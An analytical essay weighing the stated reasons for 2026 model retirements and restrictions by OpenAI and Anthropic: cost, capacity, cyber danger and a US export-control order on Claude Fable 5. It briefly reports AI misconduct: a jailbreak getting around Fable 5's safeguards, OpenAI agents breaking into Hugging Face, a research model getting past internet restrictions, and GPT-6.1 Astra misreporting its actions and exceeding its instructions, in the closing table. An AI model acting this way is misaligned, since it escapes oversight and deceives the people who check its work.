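If a customer offers to pay the full cost of keeping an old model, a developer that cares only about cost should accept. OpenAI says it may be possible "in some cases" to sell customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which is evidence that cost is a motive. If a developer refused such offers without giving another reason, steering would be a more likely explanation.

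### OpenAI's shutdown of 23 October 2026

OpenAI carried out its largest set of API retirements on the planned day. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counted seventeen model identifiers on the list, including versions that customers had fine-tuned, or trained further for their own purposes. Four days later, Batista (2026) confirmed in *Fim de uma era*, a report in the Brazilian magazine BIT, that OpenAI had switched off old versions of GPT-4 and o1, and mentioned no delay. The shutdown also removed the version of GPT-4 that nearly 2,500 of the biomedical papers had used.

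OpenAI had emailed developers in April, about six months ahead, saying the retirements would improve reliability and simplify the choice of models. The email didn't mention cost or capacity. One developer on OpenAI's forum replied that the company's explanation was "simply not a good enough reason" to withdraw models people had relied on for years and spent a lot of time fine-tuning.

OpenAI has kept adding models since, which has complicated the choice again. On 18 November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol to customers who were about to lose GPT-5, but by early December it was recommending GPT-6.2 Sol. A customer who had started testing in November would have faced a new choice within weeks.

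Reliability is easier to test, at least in principle. Fewer models would give engineers less to maintain, and OpenAI could use the freed processors to cope with busy periods. So "reliability" may be a politer way of saying that old models took up staff and hardware. IBTimes Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?*, published in the week after the shutdown, cites a monitoring service that had counted 45 incidents at OpenAI in ninety days. It describes several problems between 20 and 27 October but links none of them to the retirements. A clear fall in incidents over the following months would slightly support OpenAI's reason, though other changes to its systems could have the same effect.

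The order in which OpenAI retired its GPT-4.1 models doesn't fit a simple cost explanation. It removed GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest, in October but kept the larger GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini until January. Nano should have needed the least hardware. Perhaps hardly anyone used it, but OpenAI hasn't published usage figures for the three models. Digital Matters points out that OpenAI's notice of the January retirements gives no reason for allowing three months instead of the promised six.

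### Figures that would settle the cost claim

Anthropic's claim that each additional model adds cost is almost certainly true, although its critics think the cost is low. Outsiders can't test whether that cost led to any particular retirement, and they can't test the capacity reason either. They also can't test OpenAI's two reasons for the October shutdown, because simplification is too vague to check and they can't tell how large a part reliability played.

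Developers could make these reasons testable without revealing much. For each retired model, they would need to publish how many processors it occupied in its last three months, how busy those processors were, and how many hours engineers spent maintaining it. They would need to publish the same figures for the models they kept, because high cost doesn't explain why a model was retired if the developer kept a more expensive and less popular one. To support a capacity claim, they would also have to show how they used the processors afterwards. Anthropic already writes a report on each model it retires, and could include all of this.

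Cost would be a convincing explanation if the retired models had answered 1 percent of requests while occupying 15 percent of the processors, but the developer would need another reason if they had occupied only 1 percent of the processors and taken little of the engineers' time.

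## Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would withhold Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had built, from the public. About fifty companies and organisations could use it through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic cited danger as its reason, but critics suspected that the real reasons were cost and capacity, which the company usually cites when it retires old models. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone.

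### The reason Anthropic gave

Anthropic gave its official explanation in the model's *System Card* (2026). In testing, Mythos Preview had found zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers, and had exploited them without human help. This skill could help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Anthropic wrote that it had decided against a general release "largely due to these capabilities". The word "largely" allows for another reason, but Anthropic's overview of the decision mentions neither cost nor computing power.

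In a passage of the launch announcement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but eventually wanted customers to have models of that class. It said this would require better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, which it would first try out on a less risky Opus model. This stated reason is easier to test than most because Anthropic said in advance what would have to change before a wider release.

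Anthropic wrote in the system card that its decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview did not stem from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, it had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and AI that automates research, and had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Admitting that the policy was not the reason counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, because a company trying to pass off a commercial decision as a safety one would have found it convenient to say that its rules left it no choice. But because no published rule required the decision, outsiders have no threshold to compare the model with and can't predict what Anthropic would have done with a model half as good at hacking.

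### How dangerous the model was

Anthropic's own tests support its description of the model. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking problems, on each of ten attempts. In another test, CyberGym, a model has to reproduce known flaws in real open-source software from written descriptions. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83 percent of the 1,507 tasks, compared with 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model.

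Anthropic also gave the model a collection of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did it reliably. Almost all of its successes relied on the same two bugs, though, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, which normally limits what an attacker can reach. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

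Anthropic also summarises results from unnamed outside testers, who used cyber ranges, which are practice networks with realistic weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. Mythos Preview was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a range that simulated the computers controlling industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The practice networks also had no active defenders. The results therefore show that the model could attack small, poorly protected company networks on its own, which is alarming in itself, but not that it could break into every system.

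Anthropic gave the testers access and wrote the summary, so these findings are not fully independent. The American government's response is useful as more independent evidence. In late April, Anthropic proposed giving about seventy more organisations access, and the White House objected on security grounds. The Wall Street Journal reported this in an article that Hindustan Times also ran, as *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Government agencies were already using the model, and the administration was fighting Anthropic in two court cases, so its officials had little reason to help the company exaggerate.

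Outside experts mostly thought the danger was real but disagreed about its size. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that cybersecurity experts agreed the capabilities mattered, but not all accepted the most alarming claims. Willison found the risks credible and thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was dangerous, and this was very probably true. But that doesn't establish that Anthropic withheld the model for this reason, because it could also have been too expensive to release.

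### The exposed draft

The best evidence for the rival explanation comes from Anthropic itself. On 26 March, twelve days before the announcement, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company had accidentally left a draft blog post about the model in a publicly searchable online store, among nearly 3,000 unpublished files. Two security researchers, one from LayerX Security and one from the University of Cambridge, found and reviewed the files. Anthropic blamed human error for the exposure and described the files as early drafts of content it had considered publishing, so there is no real doubt that the draft was genuine.

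In the draft, Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, quotes the same passage and another in which Anthropic called Mythos "a large, compute-intensive model".

The draft gave security reasons as well as cost. Anthropic wrote that the model was far ahead of any other in its cyber capabilities and was an early sign of a wave of models that would exploit flaws faster than defenders could cope with. It therefore planned to give organisations early access so that they could strengthen their software first. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. If so,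 the forecast was sound, and the defenders' head start lasted about six months.

In the draft, Anthropic cited danger to explain who would get the model first, and cost to explain at least part of why everyone else would have to wait. In the published passage about wider release, it named safeguards as the condition and did not mention efficiency. Its engineers may have made the model cheaper to run in the meantime, or its safety staff may have become more worried. An editor may have thought that customers didn't need to hear about running costs, or the company may have decided that citing danger made a better story. No public information distinguishes between these possibilities, and outsiders don't know how old the draft was when Fortune saw it.

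The draft is strong evidence that cost was an obstacle in March, because Anthropic wrote it before anyone was arguing about the subject. It is weaker evidence of concealment. Anthropic drafted it as a public blog post, so it had evidently considered telling all its customers that the model was too expensive to release widely, which a company hiding an embarrassing motive would be unlikely to do.

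### Other people who blamed computing power

Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI told investors Anthropic had delayed the model because it was short of computing power. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers and investors, so it benefits if they believe that a shortage, rather than caution, held Anthropic back. It also had no obvious way of knowing what Anthropic's executives were thinking. Misleading investors can have legal consequences, so the claim is slightly more credible than a remark to a journalist, but it is still a competitor's opinion about Anthropic's motives.

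The Journal reported that some White House advisers who were in contact with Anthropic about the model, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, had speculated that Anthropic restricted the release partly because it had limited computing power. Some officials also worried that adding seventy organisations would leave Anthropic without enough computing power for the government to use Mythos effectively. The Decoder reported in *White House worried about compute limits* that new capacity from deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to arrive.

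If those officials were right, Anthropic would have struggled to serve 120 organisations, let alone the public. But Anthropic had proposed the expansion, so it presumably thought it could manage. It declined to comment for Bloomberg's article on the dispute, *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026).

The Information reported that Anthropic's annualised sales more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, and that its products became less reliable because its servers couldn't keep up with demand. A company in that position would have found it hard to give everyone access to a model that needed unusually large amounts of computing power. But the report is about the company as a whole and doesn't show why Anthropic restricted Mythos.

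### What Amodei has said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has confirmed the shortage. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with the journalist Emily Chang, he said that Anthropic had planned for its computing needs to grow tenfold in a year. But its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a rate that would have produced about eightyfold growth over a year (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). Amodei did not think that Anthropic had, by any reasonable standard, bought too little computing power. He said a company with enough demand could always get more, but "it might just take a month or two".

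He denies that this was why Anthropic withheld the model. In the same interview he said that releasing Mythos would have helped the company commercially, and that it held back because of the cyber risks. In October he made the point more strongly in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. According to Constantin, Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and did not make them generally available until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were in place. Amodei thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

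His dates are right, but they make the sacrifice look longer than it was. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Developers always need time to test a model and finish training it, so much of those six weeks was probably ordinary preparation. The decision announced in April can explain at most the nine weeks of delay that followed.

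Nine weeks is also roughly the "month or two" that Amodei said it could take to obtain more computing power, so his description of the shortage is compatible with either explanation of the delay. However, he was talking about the market in general, and the match may be a coincidence.

Someone defending Anthropic might point out that Mythos Preview used little computing power while access was restricted. That would be true of almost any model with fifty customers. The processors a model needs depend on three things:

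processors needed = customers × requests per customer × processor time per request

Suppose, as an invented example, that a general release brought in 50,000 customers, each making a tenth as many requests as one of the 50 partners. With a thousand times as many customers, Anthropic would need a hundred times as many processors. Low usage during the restricted phase therefore shows that Anthropic had enough processors for that phase, but it is almost no evidence about whether Anthropic had enough for a general release.

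Despite the shortage, Anthropic could have managed some form of public release by charging a very high price, limiting how much each customer could use the model or keeping a waiting list. But customers already complaining about unreliable service might not have welcomed a launch that most of them could barely use.

### What had changed by June

Fable 5 came with the kind of safeguards Anthropic had said it needed. When a request looks dangerous, the system passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate security and scientific work would also go to Opus. Fortune (2026) reported early data from Anthropic showing that at least 95 percent of sessions ran entirely on Fable.

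This was a change from April, when Anthropic used software to monitor its partners for misuse but did not block their requests, because it had vetted them and wanted them to be able to look for flaws. In the system card, Anthropic said it planned to block prohibited uses and most high-risk uses in general releases of models with strong cyber skills. Its actions in June largely match that plan.

The price of this class of model has also fallen by 60 percent since the first partners used it, if two unofficial guides are right. Partners paid $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million that it wrote, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, which made it the most expensive model the company had released generally. Its successor from September, Fable 5.1, costs $10 and $50,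 according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

A lower price could mean that Anthropic had made the models cheaper to run, as it said in the draft that it would, but it could also mean that the company had more processors or had accepted a smaller profit on each request. Anthropic told Axios that Fable 5 could give customers a "lower overall cost per task" despite its price because it performed better, but this describes what customers spend, not what Anthropic spends. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Fable 5 the best model available to the public but found it considerably slower and more expensive than Opus 4.8, so any efficiency gains had not made it cheap.

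Anthropic also had two months to bring new capacity into use. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* presents the idea that large new computing deals made the June release possible as one of several theories in circulation. Anthropic has not said how much of the promised hardware was running by 9 June.

If both obstacles had eased by June, the release can't show which of them had mattered. The table lists what Anthropic would have done in each situation if it had faced only one of the obstacles.

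| Situation | If danger was the only obstacle | If capacity was the only obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready, capacity short | Withhold | Withhold |
| Safeguards ready, capacity short | Release | Withhold |
| Safeguards not ready, capacity available | Withhold | Release |
| Safeguards ready, capacity available | Release | Release |

Anthropic's situation seems to have matched the top row in April and the bottom row in June, and the two explanations predict the same thing in both rows. Only a period in the middle rows could distinguish between them, and outsiders don't know whether there was one. Knowing whether the safeguards passed their tests in early May or in the first week of June, for example, would help.

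The release of Mythos 5.1 partly resolves this problem. It is the same model as Fable 5.1, but it has looser safeguards and Anthropic sells it only to vetted organisations. Since Anthropic can supply the model to the public as Fable 5.1, a shortage of processors can't explain why it still restricts Mythos 5.1. This is close to the third row of the table, and it is what a company worried about danger would do. The evidence isn't perfect, because the government had forced Fable 5 offline in June, as Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes, and this gave Anthropic another reason to be careful.

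### The charge that it was publicity

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, thinks the danger was overblown. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he recalls that Anthropic called the model too dangerous to release and held hushed meetings in Washington, after which its valuation rose sharply. By his account, no catastrophe had happened two months later, and Anthropic "tacked some guardrails on" and sold the model to anyone who could pay.

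The timing of Fable 5's release gives this charge some support. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that it came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. In March, The Decoder had predicted that Anthropic and OpenAI would both time the release of their strongest models to suit their planned stock market listings. A company about to sell shares has reasons to put its best product on the market, but that would better explain why Anthropic released Fable 5 in June than why it withheld Mythos Preview in April.

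Marcus's other points are weaker. The absence of a catastrophe while about fifty organisations had access is little evidence of what would have happened if everyone had. Lowenkron and Anderson report that a small group of unauthorised users also got in on the day of the announcement, but that is still far from a general release. Releasing Fable 5 was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that models of this class would need new safeguards before the public could use them, because Fable 5 had new safeguards. Someone who thinks those safeguards are inadequate can fairly criticise the release, but that criticism assumes the danger was real.

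Sceptics can also point to GPT-2, an early language model whose full version OpenAI initially withheld in 2019 for fear that people would misuse the text it generated. OpenAI released the full model later that year, and it now looks harmless. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, thinks OpenAI's caution was reasonable at the time, since nobody knew what convincing text on demand would do. But he considers the two cases very different, because the fear about GPT-2 was vague, whereas Mythos could have given anyone with a credit card attacks on nearly all the world's important software.

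The outside testers' results suggest that Mowshowitz overstates what Mythos could do, since it failed against a well-configured sandbox and an industrial network. His distinction still holds, because Anthropic could point to specific flaws that the model had found. Amodei told Chang that Mythos had found 271 new flaws in Firefox. GPT-2 shows that a developer can be sincerely and publicly wrong about a danger, which is a reason to look at the tests, but it is little evidence of Anthropic's motives seven years later.

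Anthropic's main reply is that withholding the model cost it money. Months of lost sales would normally be good evidence against a publicity stunt, but how much Anthropic lost depends on whether it could have served the public. If it lacked the processors, withholding the model in April cost it very little, and calling the model dangerous would have brought it publicity during a shortage. The reply therefore doesn't rule out the capacity explanation, because it assumes Anthropic had enough capacity.

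The safeguards on Fable 5 are better evidence that Anthropic was sincere. They send some harmless requests from paying customers to a weaker model, and users had already complained that Anthropic blocked too much. A company that cared only about appearing cautious could have advertised strict safeguards and quietly set them to interfere less. The restriction brought Anthropic a lot of attention, and Fortune (2026) valued the company at $965 billion in the week of the release. But nobody has produced a document or a witness showing that Anthropic would have released the model in April without publicity to gain.

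### Whether either reason would have been enough

Anthropic would probably still have withheld Mythos Preview in April if the model had been cheap to run, since the company had not finished the safeguards it wanted and still refuses to offer the public a version with looser safeguards. It would probably also have delayed a general release if the model had been harmless but just as expensive. In the draft, Anthropic said it would make the model much more efficient before any general release, and Amodei has confirmed that demand was exceeding the company's plans at the time.

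Either danger or cost alone would therefore probably have been enough for Anthropic to withhold the model. The evidence for this is fairly strong for danger but weaker for cost, because it depends heavily on a sentence from a draft that Anthropic never published, and because the company could have managed the cost by rationing the model or charging more for it.

Danger still looks like a bigger reason for the restriction than cost, because Anthropic chose partners that maintain important software and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. If a shortage of processors had been its only problem, Anthropic would have had no reason to care what customers did with the model and could have sold access to whoever paid most. This supports Anthropic's stated reason for the April restriction, although the company could have been more candid about the cost.

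Amodei later claimed that the public had to wait until June because of the safeguards. Outsiders can't test this without Anthropic's internal records. If the records showed that the safeguards were ready in early May and that the company then spent a month waiting for processors, his explanation would be only partial. Evidence that the processors were ready first would support his explanation.

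## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 on a government order

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 three days after its public release. The company said the US government had ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and that it could comply only by cutting off access for everyone. This explains why Anthropic suspended the model, but not why the government issued the order.

An order of this kind is a proximate cause, the last in the series of causes that led to a decision. A restaurant that closes on a health inspector's order can truthfully give the order as its reason, whether the inspector found rats or had quarrelled with the owner. Customers who want to know whether the food was safe need the inspector's reason, which the owner may not know.

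### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners only. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

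Officials asked Anthropic on Friday to withdraw the model, but the company did not. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent it a letter imposing export controls. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

Anthropic's technical staff held talks at the Commerce Department the following Monday, but the controls were still in place when the talks ended, WIRED reported in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

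### Whether the order caused the suspension

The order existed. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report, republished by Business Standard as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, quotes the demand that Anthropic apply for a licence before giving "any 'foreign person' wherever located" access. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Within hours, Anthropic shut off the two models he named and left its others running. It restored Fable 5 the day after he lifted the controls.

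The failed request on Friday is even better evidence. If Anthropic had wanted Fable 5 offline for its own reasons, such as a shortage of processors, it could have agreed to withdraw the model and let the government take the blame. Instead, it kept the model running until the letter came, so without the letter Fable 5 would almost certainly have stayed online that night.

Anthropic did not mention this request in its statement that evening or in its longer account of 30 June, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The omission matters because officials say they would not have issued the order if the company had acted on its own. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause the model, "this would have never happened". If so, customers lost Fable 5 partly because of a decision Anthropic made that afternoon.

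It is unclear how much choice the company had. An official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic. A source at the company said it got a call at 1 pm with a 90-minute deadline to take the models down and no details of the threat. Politico's reconstruction, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), reports that Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model. Officials could honestly have taken this as a refusal even if Anthropic honestly meant it as a request for evidence.

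### Whether everyone had to lose access

The order covered only foreign nationals, which in export law means people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that it "must" disable the models for all customers. It later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported instead that the company "chose" to remove the models completely.

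On the Friday night, Anthropic had hardly any alternative to the suspension. Blocking users outside the United States would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the country. Anthropic could have asked people to declare their nationality, but some would have lied, and the company faced criminal penalties. Checking nationality would have been even harder on the API, where Anthropic often doesn't know who is using the software that sends it requests. A law firm's analysis in National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warns that the controls could reach any internal tool or automated agent that passes data to the models.

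This explanation is less convincing for the following two weeks. Anthropic could have restored access first to American companies that could vouch for their own employees, especially for Mythos 5, which few organisations used. The letter also set out how to apply for licences. Anthropic did not say in either account whether it had considered these options. It may have thought a nationality check wasn't worth building for a ban it called a "misunderstanding" and hoped to end quickly. Even when Mythos 5 returned, Anthropic did not have to sort its partners' staff by nationality, because Lutnick had exempted their foreign employees too, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

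Anthropic could also have defied the order and argued in court that it was unlawful. The Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely is not an export, and three of its advisory opinions saying so, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, were still on its website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's reply as a release of its technology, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Because the law was uncertain and Anthropic could have been prosecuted, it isn't surprising that the company complied first and objected afterwards. The order could have caused the suspension even if it was unlawful.

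### The reason in the letter

Bloomberg and Reuters read the same letter and described it differently. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, in a report that Dawn carried, said he had acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

Both descriptions are defensible. Lutnick cited a rule that lets the department require a licence for something when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will obtain it. He had to assert that risk to use the rule, but he did not explain what those services might do with Fable 5 or why the risk had become unacceptable three days after the launch.

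The rule was also practical, because it allows the department to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by letter, without the public consultation that new regulations normally need. Officials who wanted Fable 5 offline that evening would have found the rule useful whatever their motive, so Lutnick's decision to cite it is weak evidence of their motive.

The order was also much broader than the danger he cited. It applied to Canadians as well as Russians, and Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's analysis from Centre Law Group, offers an innocent explanation: it is cautious to stop all foreign access first and settle the technical questions later. Anthropic defended closing the model to Americans in a similar way.

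### What officials told reporters

Officials were more specific when they spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the reasons for the letter were the reported bypass and Anthropic's refusal to pause. The official added that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own systems. Fixing Fable 5's safeguards would not have met that condition.

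David Sacks gave a similar account of the refusal under his own name the next day. He wrote that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the problem. However, Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) shows that he presented this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. He was no longer the White House's AI czar, and the decision was Lutnick's.

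Albergotti's source gave another reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over access by a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the entity was a global telecom company, and that Anthropic had cut it off without any such threat. Anthropic said nobody from the White House raised Chinese access in the conversations about the bypass and the order.

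Anthropic understood the government's concern to be the bypass, and objected that the finding was narrow. After reviewing Amazon's report, it said that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. If they are right, the bypass does not explain why the government acted against Fable 5 but not the other models.

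Whether GPT-5.5 was a comparable case depends on what the government was worried about. Anthropic judged the bypass of Fable's safeguards by what Amazon's researchers had obtained with it, but officials may have been thinking about what someone else could obtain. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself had decided the version without these safeguards was too risky to release publicly. GPT-5.5 had no equivalent of Mythos behind its safeguards, so on this view it was not comparable. An official similarly told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

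Outsiders would need the government's technical evidence to decide between these positions. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had checked Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof", but the government has not published that assessment. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of their view, and safeguards that were strong in general could still have had a gap that worried other officials.

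### What it took to lift the controls

Before the controls ended, Anthropic worked with the government on a new safeguard, which the company says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Lutnick then said his department had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. This is what one would expect if the bypass helped prompt the order.

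Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. Anthropic said the first organisations to regain access were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. This suggests that officials were worried about who could use the model's hacking abilities, not that they thought it too dangerous for anyone to run. They may also have wanted to strengthen the country's systems before the public regained access.

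Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic, which DW reported from a copy that Reuters saw. The company agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments.

A promise about future models does not make Fable 5 safer. Officials may have wanted more control over Anthropic's releases from the start, or they may have asked for more once the company needed something from them. Settlement terms show what each side could get, which isn't always what the dispute was about. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), senators complained that the department and Anthropic had negotiated "outside of public view".

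Later official accounts have added little. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, asking for the factual basis of the military intelligence finding, the technical evaluations behind it, and whether other models had the same capability (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that on 14 July the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the restrictions were based on national security concerns and were a step towards objective standards for reviewing models. The letter ordering the suspension had already cited national security, but officials had not mentioned review standards to reporters in June.

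### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Some people suspected the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the June order. In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, writing that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

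The ruling makes retaliation by this administration easier to believe, but it concerned a different decision by a different department. Hegseth's remarks show that he was pleased but don't establish that he was consulted. Sacks and a White House official both denied any connection, but they would probably have denied it even if there was one.

The government's actions before and after the order are better evidence against the theory. According to a source close to Anthropic, the government did not object when the company gave notice of Fable 5's launch, although blocking the launch would have been an easy way to punish Anthropic. Lutnick also lifted the controls while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure. However,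 Congress had by then asked whether the government was singling Anthropic out, and OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

There is much more support for a milder version of the theory, that officials acted sooner or more harshly because they distrusted Anthropic. One official told Fox Business that the company's response to the problem had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might come down to "an attitude fix". In September Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). Officials could have distrusted Anthropic without holding a grudge about the Pentagon, but these statements suggest that a company on better terms with the White House might have got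 more than an afternoon to answer Amazon's report.

### Verdicts

The evidence supports Anthropic's stated reason for suspending Fable 5. The order existed, and Anthropic would not have suspended the model that night without it. The evidence also supports Anthropic's claim that everyone had to lose access on the first night. For the rest of the eighteen days, that claim can't be tested without records of the alternatives Anthropic considered.

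Outsiders can't test the government's reason, because they can't tell whether the military intelligence risk was a serious finding or was cited mainly to meet a legal requirement. The bypass and Anthropic's response to it probably both contributed to the order, but Lutnick's letter mentioned neither, as far as published descriptions show. A lawsuit might have forced the department to explain itself. In the Pentagon case, the government had to hand over the record behind its decision, and the judge called that record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the June order, but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

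## OpenAI's training pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Between 7 August and 28 September 2026, OpenAI held back its own work or products five times, citing safety each time. No government had ordered it to, whereas Anthropic took Fable 5 offline because of a government order. Most of the five decisions concerned Astra, OpenAI's most capable line of models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October.

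Any company can cite safety when it loses nothing by doing so. OpenAI appeared to lose training time and sales through these decisions, so its actions, as well as its statements, are evidence of its reasons.

| Made public | What OpenAI held back | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements | Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity | Much of this work was still on hold on 18 August |
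| 18 August | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run for longer | The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Astra's possible Critical rating | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| 1 September | Astra's most advanced cyber features, except for a small group of testers | Astra's Critical rating | Astra came out on 3 September |
| By 25 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | A research model had got past internet restrictions | Training resumed on 1 October |
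| 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model misreported its actions and exceeded its instructions | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines two levels of danger, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools, it can find zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when told only the general goal.

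OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model it also needs them during development, since such a model could do harm before anybody outside the company has used it. OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations, executives decide, and a board committee oversees them.

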